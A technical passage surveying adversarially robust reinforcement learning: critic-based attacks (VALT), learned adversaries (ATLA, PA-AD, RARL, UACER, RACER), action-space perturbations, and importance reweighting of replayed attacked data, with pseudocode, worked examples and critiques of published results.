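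This addresses the problem of an opponent that keeps changing during training. The agent's critic takes the action as an input, so as soon as the policy changes, the critic can estimate the value of the new policy's response to an old perturbation.

Nakanishi and colleagues prove that both variants converge to a single solution, which the identity also requires. Suppose two critics differ by at most d at every state and action. Adding d to every value raises the soft worst value by exactly d, and raising some of the values never lowers it. The critics' soft worst values therefore differ by at most d, and discounting reduces the difference between their targets to at most γd. The same holds for a minimum, an average and any mixture of the two, which covers VALT-EPS. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 459 updates if each update is exact at every state and action.

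### Updating the policy against a fixed adversary

The actor's loss is the one described earlier for training on stored perturbed observations, except that the learner samples each s̃ anew from the adversary and holds the adversary fixed during the update. WocaR-SAC did not train its actor on perturbed observations in this way. In the one-state example, this loss would train a policy with slope 10 to output actions close to 1 for observations of 0.8 and 1.2, which would reduce its slope. For DDPG, the corresponding update raises Q(s, π(s̃)). Nakanishi and colleagues say that their argument also applies to deterministic policies, but they tested it only with SAC.

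They also prove that, against a fixed adversary and with an exact critic, this update never lowers the policy's value at any state and action. The proof assumes that the new policy can reach its ideal action distribution in each true state separately, which an adversary can make impossible. For example, suppose the best action equals the true state, and the adversary shows the reading 1.0 whether the true state is 0.9 or 1.1. If the policy takes action 1.0 on that reading, any change that helps in one state hurts in the other. Minimizing the loss then produces a compromise weighted by how often each state appears in the batch, so the guarantee of improvement everywhere doesn't apply.

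### The two algorithms

VALT-SOFT approximates the adversary with a small network that receives the true state and returns a distribution over perturbed observations. The prior is uniform, so it adds only a constant to that network's loss.

```
VALT-SOFT
initialise actor π, critics Q1 and Q2, target copies Q̄1 and Q̄2
initialise perturbation model ν and an empty replay buffer

for each environment step:
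    act, with ν perturbing all or some of the observations
    store (s, a, r, s′) with true states
    sample a batch from the buffer

    critic:  draw s̃′ from ν(·|s′) and a′ from π(·|s̃′)
             y = r + γ [ min(Q̄1, Q̄2)(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s̃′) ]
             move Q1(s, a) and Q2(s, a) towards y

    actor:   draw s̃ from ν(·|s) and â from π(·|s̃)
             reduce α log π(â|s̃) − min(Q1, Q2)(s, â)

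    adjust α

    every K steps: reset ν, then repeat K times:
             sample states s; draw s̃ from ν(·|s) and â from π(·|s̃)
             change ν to reduce
             β log ν(s̃|s) + min(Q1, Q2)(s, â) − α log π(â|s̃)

    move the target copies towards Q1 and Q2
```

K is 1,000 for the ant task and 2,000 for the others. Updating ν once per environment step, without resets, also worked well, but periodic retraining made learning slightly more stable. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the resets keep the adversary from getting stuck on one poor attack.

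VALT-EPS has no perturbation model to train. Each time it needs a perturbed observation for an update, it runs a short PGD search:

```
VALT-EPS
function PERTURB(s):
    s̃ = random point within ε of s
    repeat twice:
        s̃ = Π[ s̃ − η ∇ mean(Q1, Q2)(s, μ(s̃)) ]
    return a draw from the mixture:
        s̃ with weight ω
        uniform noise within ε of s with weight 1 − ω

for each environment step:
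    act, with uniform noise on all or some of the observations
    store (s, a, r, s′) and sample a batch, as in VALT-SOFT
    critic:  as in VALT-SOFT, with s̃′ = PERTURB(s′)
    actor:   as in VALT-SOFT, with s̃ = PERTURB(s)
    adjust α, raise ω on schedule, move the target copies
```

Here μ(s̃) is the mean of the policy's action distribution, and the gradient is with respect to s̃. The search ignores the entropy term. ω rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 shortly before the end, so the target gradually changes from an average under noise to an approximate hard minimum. Nakanishi and colleagues also added the smoothness penalty to the actor's loss in most of their main experiments.

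Both variants need more computation than SAC but no more environment steps. On the ant, training took 12.8 hours with SAC, 30.1 with VALT-EPS and 31.0 with VALT-SOFT. The hybrid with a separate PPO adversary took 47.9 hours and more than four times as many steps. On the half-cheetah, computing next-state values took 21 seconds per 10,000 steps with SAC and 150 with VALT-EPS, and the PGD search accounted for most of the difference. VALT-SOFT took 38 seconds, plus 90 to train its perturbation model.

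### What the 2024 preprint already contained

Nakanishi and colleagues had already published most of this method in 2024. They defined the soft-constrained adversary, derived both kinds of target, wrote the actor's loss against a fixed adversary, and gave contraction and policy improvement results. The 2025 paper added the symmetry theorem and the learned perturbation model. The theorem explains why the agent's critic is enough to find the adversary, but a learner could already run the method without it.

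SofA-SAC, the 2024 counterpart of VALT-SOFT, estimated the soft worst value by sampling. For each state, it drew 64 perturbations from a Gaussian prior and weighted them by exp(−V/β). Gaussian noise has no hard limit and may describe a real sensor better than a budget does. Nakanishi and colleagues warned that the approximation is biased and varies a lot when the prior is far from the adversary's preferred distribution.

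That problem grows with the number of coordinates. If each coordinate matters equally, the value changes linearly and the noise is uniform within the budget, the most harmful of 64 random draws does only a fraction of the damage of the worst perturbation. That fraction is about a third for the half-cheetah's 17-coordinate observation and about 13 per cent for the ant's 111 coordinates. A trained model can follow the critic's gradient instead of relying on random draws.

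The preprint also tested whether plain noise was enough. On the half-cheetah, an agent trained with one random perturbation per state had a higher natural return than SofA-SAC but was less robust to strong attacks. Raising β to 2,048 had the same effect. Choosing harmful perturbations therefore made the agent more robust to strong attacks than adding noise to the updates did.

### Exact theory, approximate training

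The symmetry theorem assumes a fixed policy and an exact critic, but neither condition holds during training. The actor changes after every batch, while the critic is still learning the value of earlier actors. The learner also evaluates the adversary's choices with slowly updated target networks. The identity may hold approximately if the policy changes little between updates, but no theorem bounds the error of the combined process.

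Critic errors affect an adversarial evaluation more than an ordinary one, because the adversary favours low values, and therefore underestimates. In the example with three perturbations, suppose the critic's estimate for the worst one is −1 instead of 2. The hard minimum then falls by 3, the VALT-EPS value with ω = 0.5 by 2, and the soft worst value at β = 10 by 1.6. A softer adversary reduces the effect of such errors, but also gives less weight to perturbations that really are harmful.

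The search for the worst observation adds an error in the opposite direction. VALT-EPS takes only two PGD steps, so it may miss the worst point on a rough critic and set the target too high. Nakanishi and colleagues say that fewer steps would severely weaken the agent's robustness.

VALT-SOFT's practical target also differs from the one in its contraction theorem. It averages the value over perturbations from ν but leaves out the penalty β · D(ν ‖ p). In the example at β = 2, this target uses 2.42 instead of the soft worst value of 4.07. That may be a better estimate of the agent's return against this adversary, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. If the values 10, 8 and 2 change to 9.9, 7.9 and 2.1 and the adversary re-optimises, each value moves by only 0.1, but the average under attack rises by 0.127, which is still more than 0.1 after discounting by 0.99. While ν stays fixed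 between retrainings, the target is an ordinary evaluation against a fixed adversary and the usual contraction argument applies, but retraining ν can reintroduce the problem.

Nakanishi and colleagues attribute VALT's advantage over the hybrid with a PPO adversary partly to VALT's softness. They relate this softness to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each side favours its better options without always taking the best one. Small changes in value then change behaviour gradually, whereas a hard minimum can jump from one observation to another. Softness may help VALT-SOFT, but it is a weaker explanation for VALT-EPS, because the VALT-EPS adversary puts all its weight on the PGD point by the end of training.

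### What happens without the attack in each update

An ablation on the ant kept the attack in the critic's target but removed it from the actor's loss. Without the smoothness penalty, this change cut the natural return from 6,251 to 3 for VALT-EPS and from 3,293 to 993 for VALT-SOFT. The drop resembles the collapse of WocaR-SAC and fits the same explanation, that the critic's target assumed attacks the actor had not been trained against. Nakanishi and colleagues did not report whether the penalty would have prevented it.

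Removing the attack from the critic's target did no such harm. Without the smoothness penalty, the worst score across attacks rose slightly, from 741 to 1,128 for VALT-EPS and from 74 to 157 for VALT-SOFT. Those agents were fragile with or without the attack in the target, so Nakanishi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the penalty.

| Ant agent, with smoothness penalty | Natural return | PGD attack on its own critic | Lowest return under a learned adversary | Worst score across attacks |
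|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALT-EPS | 6,332 | 1,487 | 1,738 | 1,487 |
| VALT-EPS, no attack in the critic's target | 6,204 | 3,462 | 1,155 | 1,155 |
| VALT-SOFT | 6,719 | 2,757 | 3,684 | 2,757 |
| VALT-SOFT, no attack in the critic's target | 6,590 | 1,902 | 1,398 | 1,398 |

The worst score fell for both variants, but the drop for VALT-EPS is well within the noise. The drop for VALT-SOFT is larger than the variation between test episodes would explain. However, each row describes a single agent, the median of eight training runs, so differences between runs could account for some of the drop.

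The worst score also understates the effect, because a PGD attack on the agent's own critic is a different test for each agent. A critic that has learned how much attacks reduce long-run return may direct PGD to more damaging observations, which makes the attack stronger. Learned adversaries don't use the agent's critic. Each variant had four of them, and the agent with the attack in its critic's target scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons.

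Nakanishi and colleagues had reported a clearer benefit in the preprint, where removing the attack from the critic's updates in EpsA-SAC, the predecessor of VALT-EPS, made results more variable and weakened robustness. Together, the tests suggest that training the actor on perturbed observations is essential, while the attack in the critic's target adds a smaller benefit that depends on the rest of the method.

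Nakanishi and colleagues call the robust critic a reliable indicator of worst-case performance. The ant results partly support this, since the attack on the critic was the most damaging one for both complete agents. On the half-cheetah, however, VALT-SOFT had a return of 4,480 under that attack and only 3,584 against an adversary trained with SAC.

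## Learning a separate adversary from replayed data

VALT takes its attacks from the agent's own critic. The older approach uses reinforcement learning to train a separate adversary, which learns by trial and error which perturbations most reduce the agent's total reward over an episode. Whether the adversary can learn from a replay buffer depends on where it intervenes. Falsified observations act through the agent's policy, so old records become outdated as that policy changes. When the adversary instead pushes on the robot's body, old records stay correct if they include the push, because its effect depends on physics rather than on the policy.

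### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021. The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state s and returns a perturbation Δ. The learner pulls s + Δ back inside the attack budget and shows the result to the agent. One round has four steps:

1. The agent stays frozen while the adversary perturbs a batch of its observations and receives the negative of its reward.
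2. PPO updates the adversary on this batch and then discards it.
3. The adversary stays frozen while the agent collects its own batch, acting on perturbed observations.
4. PPO updates the agent and discards this batch too.

The frozen agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary doesn't need access to the agent's weights and gradients, as a PGD attack does.

A replay buffer would bring back the moving-opponent problem for the adversary. It would also fill the agent's training data with attacks by earlier adversaries, because ATLA trains the agent on perturbed observations. PPO avoids both problems by using only the latest batch.

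Collecting fresh batches for each of two learners doubles the number of environment steps. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, PPO took 10 million steps on the ant task and 5 million on the others, while the alternating methods took 20 million and 10 million, respectively. The next table gives the worst score across attacks.

| Task | PPO | PPO with smoothness penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
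| Half-cheetah | −128 | 2,839 | 3,504 | 3,235 |
| Hopper | 871 | 1,528 | 1,806 | 1,020 |
| Walker | 540 | 281 | 2,359 | 1,625 |
| Ant | −404 | 3,196 | 2,408 | 2,700 |

ATLA beat the smoothness penalty on three tasks but not on the ant task. Every ATLA agent except the walker was also trained with the penalty, so the learned adversary seems to have made the ant agent worse.

### Choosing the harmful action first

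The ant's adversary has to output 111 numbers at every step, which makes learning by trial and error slow. PA-AD (Sun et al., 2022) avoids this by having its network output only the direction in which to push the agent's action. A gradient search then finds an observation that pushes the action that way. The network outputs 8 numbers on the ant, 6 on the half-cheetah and the walker, and 3 on the hopper. Unlike ATLA's adversary, PA-AD needs the gradients of the agent's policy. Alternating training with this adversary is called PA-ATLA.

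PA-ATLA scored higher than ATLA only on the ant, where the reduction is largest. This fits the purpose of the design, but each score comes from a single median agent.

Giving the adversary a smaller choice doesn't make old records reusable, because the harm a push does still depends on the agent's policy. In the earlier one-state example, the most harmful push is upward for the old policy but downward for the new one.

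### A SAC agent with a PPO adversary

In the hybrid SAC-PPO, only the agent has a replay buffer. The buffer stores true states and executed actions, and the current adversary recomputes the perturbations of s and s′ at every update. The adversary learns exactly as in ATLA, so neither side trains on an outdated opponent's reactions.

| Task | Agent's steps | Adversary's extra steps | Agent's steps per adversary batch |
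|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1.0 million | 5.0 million | 410 |
| Hopper | 0.5 million | 5.0 million | 205 |
| Walker | 1.5 million | 5.0 million | 614 |
| Ant | 3.0 million | 10.0 million | 614 |

The adversary uses between 77 and 91 per cent of all steps. The agent could also learn from much of that experience, since it consists of true states, executed actions and their outcomes, all collected under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues' pseudocode stores only the agent's own steps, so the hybrid may waste useful data.

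It was also hard to tune. The best learning rate for the adversary's policy was 0.00003 on the half-cheetah and the hopper but a hundred times higher, 0.003, on the walker. The finished agents were only moderately robust. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that training the two learners meant finding a sharp saddle point, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone, and that this requires carefully balancing their learning speeds.

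### Adversaries that push on the body

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues, lets the adversary apply forces to the agent's body. Both players see the true state. The agent chooses a₁, the adversary chooses a₂, and physics determines the outcome from both:

P(r, s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

This probability doesn't depend on either player's policy. A stored record (s, a₁, a₂, r, s′) therefore remains a correct sample of the dynamics however much the players change, for the same reason that an ordinary transition does. A joint critic Q(s, a₁, a₂) can reuse it with the target

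y = r + γ [ Q̄(s′, a₁′, a₂′) − α log π₁(a₁′|s′) ], with a₁′ drawn from π₁(·|s′) and a₂′ from π₂(·|s′)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the current policies of the agent and the adversary. The agent's actor raises this critic's value and the adversary's actor lowers it, so both can share one buffer and one set of critics.

If the critic doesn't receive a₂, its target looks almost the same:

y₁ = r + γ [ Q̄₁(s′, a₁′) − α log π₁(a₁′|s′) ]

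The difference lies in r and s′, which now reflect pushes that the critic can't see. The learner is in effect training in an environment with the dynamics

P_B(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ β(a₂ | s, a₁) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over a₂

where β is the share of matching records in the buffer in which the adversary played a₂. The old opponents have become part of the physics. An adversary's critic that receives only a₂ has the same fault in reverse.

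An example is a one-step task with reward −(a₁ + a₂ − 1)², where the adversary can push by any amount from −0.3 to 0.3.

| Agent's action | Reward if the adversary plays −0.3 | Reward if the adversary plays +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.36 |

Suppose the adversary played +0.3 in every stored record and has just switched to −0.3. A critic that takes only a₁ as input rates 0.7 highest, but that action now earns −0.36. A joint critic also takes the adversary's push as input, so it can evaluate each action against −0.3 and rate 1.3 highest. Its estimates are reliable only if the buffer also contains other pushes, because otherwise it has to extrapolate from +0.3 to −0.3.

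For observation attacks the agent's ordinary critic already does this job, which is why VALT needs no second one.

### Adding to the action

The storage problem is simpler still if the adversary interferes with the action itself. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed two versions for DDPG in 2019. In one, the environment occasionally executes the adversary's action instead of the agent's. In the other, it executes a mixture:

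u = (1 − m) a₁ + m a₂

With a mixing weight of m = 0.1, if the agent chooses 1 and the adversary chooses −1, the executed action u is 0.8. The reward and next state depend only on the state s and on u, so the buffer needs to store only (s, u, r, s′) and the critic needs to learn only Q(s, u). Old records remain valid when m changes during training.

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, make use of this freedom. Their method, A2P-SAC, stores the executed mixture and trains its critic towards

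y = r + γ [ Q̄(s′, (1 − m) a₁′ + m a₂′) − (1 − m) α log π₁(a₁′|s′) ]

Their printed critic loss samples new actions at the stored state s. Taken literally, this would pair the stored reward with an action that didn't produce it, so an implementation should evaluate the critic at the stored action u.

A2P-SAC starts with m = 0.1 and adjusts it based on the distance between the two players' actions. The formula raises m when the distance falls below its moving average. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' explanation that they weaken the attack when the adversary's action is close to the agent's.

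They trained agents for one million steps on hopper, walker, half-cheetah and humanoid tasks, then tested each task under 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P-SAC was more robust overall than both plain SAC and SAC with a fixed weight m, most clearly on the hopper and walker. A fixed m had been hard to choose in earlier trials. At m = 0.2, ordinary return fell sharply on the hopper and half-cheetah, while at m = 0.01 the agents kept their ordinary return but usually coped less well with changes in mass.

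Liu and colleagues also perturbed the hopper's observations. At their preferred setting, the return fell from 3,043 to 2,621, but they give no figure for plain SAC, so the result doesn't show that training against action attacks protects against perturbed observations.

### Physical parameters, noise and gradual opponents

M2TD3, which Tanabe and co-authors published in 2022, replaces the opponent's moves with uncertain physical parameters ω, such as a body part's mass. The critic receives them as an input, with the target

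y = r + γ Q̄(s′, π(s′), ω)

The parameters ω stay constant during an episode, so the target uses the ω stored with the transition. The learner then trains the actor at the ω where the critic's value is lowest. A transition recorded with a light robot still correctly describes that robot, even if the actor is currently being trained for heavy ones. The method needs a simulator in which the trainer can set ω, and it doesn't address false observations.

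In 2020 Kamalaruban and co-authors focused on the game between the two learners, training them with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the policies don't settle on a poor local solution. In a SAC version that later studies use as a baseline, the noise halves about every 14,000 steps.

QARL, by Reddi and co-authors (2024), starts training with a weak adversary. A temperature controls the adversary's rationality, meaning how strongly it favours its best moves over random ones. In later comparisons, QARL draws this temperature from a distribution whose mean starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.001, so the adversary acts almost randomly at first and then increasingly favours its best moves.

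### UACER and its five critics

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on QARL and uses SAC for both players. Each player has its own replay buffer, one actor and five critics. In each of 200 iterations, the players first run five episodes to update the adversary, then five more to update the agent.

Every record contains both players' actions, so a joint critic could be trained on the data. But each critic receives only its own player's action, so the transitions it learns from still reflect the behavior of old opponents. With 500-step episodes, each buffer gains about 2,500 records per iteration, or 500,000 over the whole run, which is half its capacity of one million. The pseudocode never clears the buffers, so at the end of training the agent's critics still learn from encounters with the first adversary.

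UACER tries to steady the value estimates instead. It replaces SAC's minimum of two critics with an optimistic average:

Q_E = mean of the five critics + b · standard deviation of the five critics

The weight b starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the last iteration. If the critics give 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, the estimate is 103.2 at the start and 100.6 at the end. This decline is meant to encourage exploration early on and caution later. To keep the critics different, the learner initialises them separately and varies their activation functions, the simple curves each layer applies to its outputs.

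Averaging reduces errors that differ between critics, but it can't remove an error that all five share. All five train on the same old opponents, so they may agree on an outdated value. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that the estimate converges to the true value, but they assume every critic is unbiased and treat the average of five critics as if it had no error.

They tested UACER on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo benchmarks. The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step, with a maximum return of 500. After training, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the average return over five training runs, with the published spread.

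| Method | Cartpole swing-up | Walker run | Hopper hop | Cheetah run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| Langevin training | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
| Hand-designed curriculum | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

The spread that Wu and colleagues report as a standard error can't be one, because the standard error of five non-negative scores can't exceed their mean, and QARL's cartpole entry has a mean of 111 and a spread of 189. If the spreads are standard deviations, the results support a clear gain for UACER on the walker and the hopper and a probable one on the cartpole, where QARL's scores varied widely. The gain on the cheetah could be due to chance.

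UACER also did best in tests without an adversary, in which Wu and colleagues varied properties such as mass and friction. Replacing the optimistic average with SAC's minimum hurt performance more than removing the ensemble or the measures that keep its critics different. Using more than five critics helped little and sometimes lowered performance. UACER trained more steadily than the baselines on three tasks, but on the cheetah task four of the five baselines, including plain SAC, had smaller drops in performance between evaluations.

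### RACER and the restrained adversary

The same researchers later introduced RACER in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). RACER again uses SAC for both players, separate buffers, and critics that receive only their own player's action. It returns to using two critics per player and taking the minimum of their estimates in the target. It also changes the adversary's reward and adds a penalty on disagreement between the critics.

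The adversary's reward is

r₂ = −( r + R(s) )

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) measures how close the agent is to losing control. For the walker, R grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans or moves too fast. Suppose the agent earns 0.4 while walking safely and 0.1 with its torso at 0.9. An ordinary adversary prefers the second state, with a reward of −0.1 instead of −0.4. If R adds 0.3 there, the adversary gets −0.4 in both states and gains nothing by knocking the agent down.

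An adversary that eases off in risky states keeps the buffer from filling with falls that teach the agent little. In a test on the walker, this adversary led to higher returns than one that ignored the risk or one that pressed harder. But the game is no longer zero-sum, and the adversary no longer looks for the worst case, so the agent could miss practice in the recoveries it needs.

The second part adds to the critics' loss the term

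λ · mean of ( Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) )² / (4S)

where S is the average size of the critics' estimates and λ = 0.0001. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) This penalty is too small to do much. Both critics train towards the same target, so their combined squared error is always at least half the squared difference between them. The penalty can therefore never exceed λ/(2S) of the ordinary loss. An agent that earns 0.5 per step has values near 50, which makes the limit about one part in a million.

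The published results for different values of λ look more like noise than an effect. Average scores on all four tasks were higher at 0.0001 than without the penalty, lower at 0.001, and higher again at 0.01.

After training a new adversary against each frozen agent, Wu and colleagues reported these returns:

| Method | Walker run | Hopper stand | Cheetah run | Cartpole balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
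| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin training | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| Hand-designed curriculum | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but with five runs each, none of its leads over the best baseline is clearly larger than the noise. UACER is not among the baselines, but it can be roughly compared with RACER on the walker and the cheetah, where the other methods' scores are identical in the two studies. UACER scored higher than RACER on the walker (342 against 300) and about the same on the cheetah.

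Neither study tested plain SAC against a new adversary, although this test needs only a frozen agent. In the RACER results, SAC without an attack scored 261 on the walker and 275 on the cheetah, and UACER and RACER scored higher than this under attack. Their critics may therefore have made them better at the task in general, and testing SAC with UACER's critics and no adversary would have helped to separate this effect from that of adversarial training. Both studies used only forces as attacks, so they provide no evidence about false observations.

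### Planning ahead in an unstable game

A learned adversary's advantage over a critic-based attack is that it tries out its attacks in the environment, so it doesn't depend on value estimates being accurate for actions that are rare in the critic's training data. The main argument for a learned adversary is that it learns from the consequences of its attacks over many steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the robust Sarsa attack made the ant and the half-cheetah almost stop, while a learned adversary made both run the wrong way. But a critic that has learned the value of states under attack can in principle account for effects just as far ahead.

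The main argument against learning a separate adversary is that two learners that keep adapting to each other may never settle. In the one-step task, an agent that adapts fully to a push of −0.3 plays 1.3. The adversary then switches to +0.3, the agent moves to 0.7, and the adversary switches back. Each side responds optimally to the other's last move, but the agent's worst case stays at −0.36, while playing 1.0 would guarantee at least −0.09. A joint critic with perfectly valid data does not prevent this cycle if the actor trains only against the latest adversary. Training against the lowest value over all allowed pushes, as M2TD3 does over physical parameters, would lead the agent to play 1.0.

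Old opponents in the buffer can help here. If half the stored pushes are −0.3 and half are +0.3, a critic that takes only a₁ as input also recommends 1.0. This resembles fictitious play, a game theory method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. This effect could be one reason UACER works as well as it does with critics that don't take the opponent's action as input. But the benefit depends on the mix of old opponents. With nine pushes of +0.3 for every one of −0.3, the same critic recommends 0.76, and the agent's worst case falls to −0.29.

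A learned adversary also increases the data and computation needed for training. UACER uses half of its episodes to train the adversary and updates five critics for each player. Wu and colleagues argue that running the critics in parallel keeps the extra training time small, but this doesn't reduce the number of episodes. A joint critic could, because both players could then learn from every record.

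## Reweighting and recomputing stored attacks

A learner can correct an outdated record either by reweighting it, which multiplies its contribution by an importance ratio, or by keeping the parts that are still valid and recomputing the rest. *Mitigating Off-Policy Bias in Actor-Critic Methods with One-Step Q-learning* (2022) describes importance sampling, a form of reweighting, as the usual correction for old data in actor-critic methods. VALT uses recomputation, taking s, a, r and s′ from the buffer and generating new perturbations.

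An ordinary SAC critic needs no ratio because it takes the action as an input. The learner needs ratios when it estimates a quantity that averages over actions, such as the value of a state, the value to an adversary of showing a certain observation, or the total reward over several steps.

### The ratio for one attacked step

Suppose the agent was in the true state s, an old adversary showed it s̃, and an old policy chose a. The probability of that perturbation and action was

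ν_old(s̃|s) · π_old(a|s̃)

and physics then produced r and s′ with probability P(r, s′|s, a). For the current adversary and policy, only the first two factors change. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore cancels the physics:

w = [ ν(s̃|s) / ν_old(s̃|s) ] · [ π(a|s̃) / π_old(a|s̃) ]

If the learner only wants to know how the current policy would do when shown the same s̃, the adversary's factor drops out:

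w = π(a|s̃) / π_old(a|s̃)

Both probabilities are conditioned on s̃ because s̃ was the policy's input. In the earlier one-state example, the true state is 1 and the stored observation is 1.2. For that observation, the old policy outputs 1.5 and the new one outputs 1.3. If both policies have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the stored action is 1.5, the correct ratio is 0.61, whereas computing it from the true state would give 0.08.

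The adversary's factor causes more trouble. A PGD attack from a fixed starting point shows a single observation in each state, so the current attack has no chance of showing most old perturbations, and their records get a weight of zero. The learner can avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the action:

w = π(a|s̃_new) / π_old(a|s̃_old)

The ratio's numerator uses a fresh attack on the current policy, and its denominator uses the stored attack. In the example, the fresh attack shows the current policy 0.8 and the policy responds with 0.5 on average, so the stored action of 1.5 gets a ratio of about 0.000004. This ratio is correct, but it gives the record almost no weight in training. A learner that recomputes the attack can still use the same record to train its critic on the action 1.5 and its actor in the recorded state.

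For DDPG and TD3, these ratios are zero or undefined unless the learner treats their exploration noise as part of the policy.

Weights work better on newly sampled perturbations. In SofA-SAC, Nakanishi and colleagues weight these separately for each replayed state, so they never multiply the weights together over time.

### Ratios over a trajectory

To reweight the return of a whole trajectory, the learner has to multiply the ratios of all its steps:

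W = w₀ · w₁ · … · w_{T−1}

A ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight of about 0.00003 after 100 steps, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 13,800. Simulated locomotion episodes often last 1,000 steps.

Trajectory weights can vary enormously even when the ratio at each step averages 1. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, show that if the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean squared weight over T steps is the one-step mean square raised to the power T. Suppose each ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. The one-step mean square is 1.01, so the mean squared weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. The average weight is still 1, but the median is about 0.007, so a few trajectories with enormous weights determine the estimate.

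Small changes in a policy can cause this. If a normal distribution's mean moves by d standard deviations, the mean squared ratio is exp(d²). Shifting each of the ant's eight torques by a tenth of a standard deviation makes this 1.08 per step and about 3,000 after 100 steps. An attack that shifts every torque by half a standard deviation makes it 7.4 per step and more than 3,000 after five steps.

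Reweighting can't make up for missing data either. If an attack leads to an action that the old policy never took, no stored trajectory shows what happens after that action.

Reusing one buffer many times adds another error. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2022) shows that evaluating a policy on the same replay buffer used to optimise it overestimates its performance, because the optimiser favours policies that give large weights to trajectories that happened to go well. An adversary trained on reweighted records would presumably favour trajectories in which the agent happened to fail, so its attacks would look stronger than they are.

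### Truncated, per-decision and windowed weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weight. Capping limits the variance but introduces a bias, which is a particular problem for attacks. Suppose a disastrous action with reward −10 has a probability of 0.01 without an attack and 0.5 under attack, and all other actions earn 0. The expected reward under attack is −5. To estimate this from unattacked data, the learner must give the disastrous action a weight of 50. With a cap of 10, the estimate is −1, which understates the expected loss by four fifths.

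Per-decision weights reduce the variance without adding bias. A reward can't depend on actions taken after it, so the learner multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

estimate = mean of [ w₀ r₀ + γ w₀w₁ r₁ + γ² w₀w₁w₂ r₂ + … ]

If every ratio is 1.1, the tenth reward gets a weight of 2.6 instead of 13,800. Later rewards still have long products.

A weighted estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 100, 200 and 300 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 12. The ordinary estimate is 1,217, about four times the highest return in the data. The weighted estimate is 297. The weighted estimator has some bias, which disappears as the number of trajectories grows.

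The learner can also cut trajectories into short windows and restart the product of ratios at 1 in each window, so a ten-step window multiplies at most ten ratios. But the estimate then ignores how the agent reached the window's first state, so windows collected without an attack start from a different mix of states than an attacked agent would visit.

### Correcting the mix of states

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced a way to correct the states without a long product. It weights each step by the relative frequency of its state under the two policies, multiplied by a single action ratio. Applied to a buffer and an attack, the weight would be

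w = [ d(s; π, ν) / ρ_B(s) ] · [ probability of a in s under the current policy and attack / probability of a in s in the buffer ]

where d(s; π, ν) is the share of time the attacked agent spends in s and ρ_B(s) is the share of s in the buffer. The learner doesn't know the state ratio and has to estimate it from data.

The 2018 method also needs the exact behaviour policy, which is awkward for a buffer filled by thousands of successive policies. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) discusses this difficulty and points to DualDICE, a method by Nachum and co-authors that learns one ratio for each state-action pair and doesn't need the behaviour policy. These ratios can also become very large, but *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) finds that the problems where this happens are more unusual than those where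 long products fail.

None of these three works involves an adversary. The theory should carry over to a fixed policy and a fixed attack, because together they map true states to actions, as an ordinary policy does. But during training both change with every update, so the state ratio would need updating too. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest future work on methods that adapt old replay data to current conditions.

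Reweighting adds no new experience, even when the state ratio is exact. In the earlier walker example, the robot leans dangerously in one of every 1,000 unattacked steps and in one of every five under attack, so the correct weight for a leaning state is 200. A buffer of a million unattacked transitions contains only 1,000 leaning states, and those 1,000 would carry a fifth of the total training weight.

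### Attacks that preserve part of the reward

The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues combine a one-step ratio with recomputation. They are meant to solve a problem with attacks of fixed strength, which may be harmless on open ground but make a narrow bridge impossible to cross, so that the agent always falls and learns nothing about crossing.

The adversary therefore has to leave part of the return within reach. Let f be the preservation level, between 0 and 1. After an attack, an agent that has adapted to it must still be able to earn at least

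worst-case return + f · (return without attack − worst-case return)

If the best return from some state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, f = 0.6 requires that 68 remain attainable.

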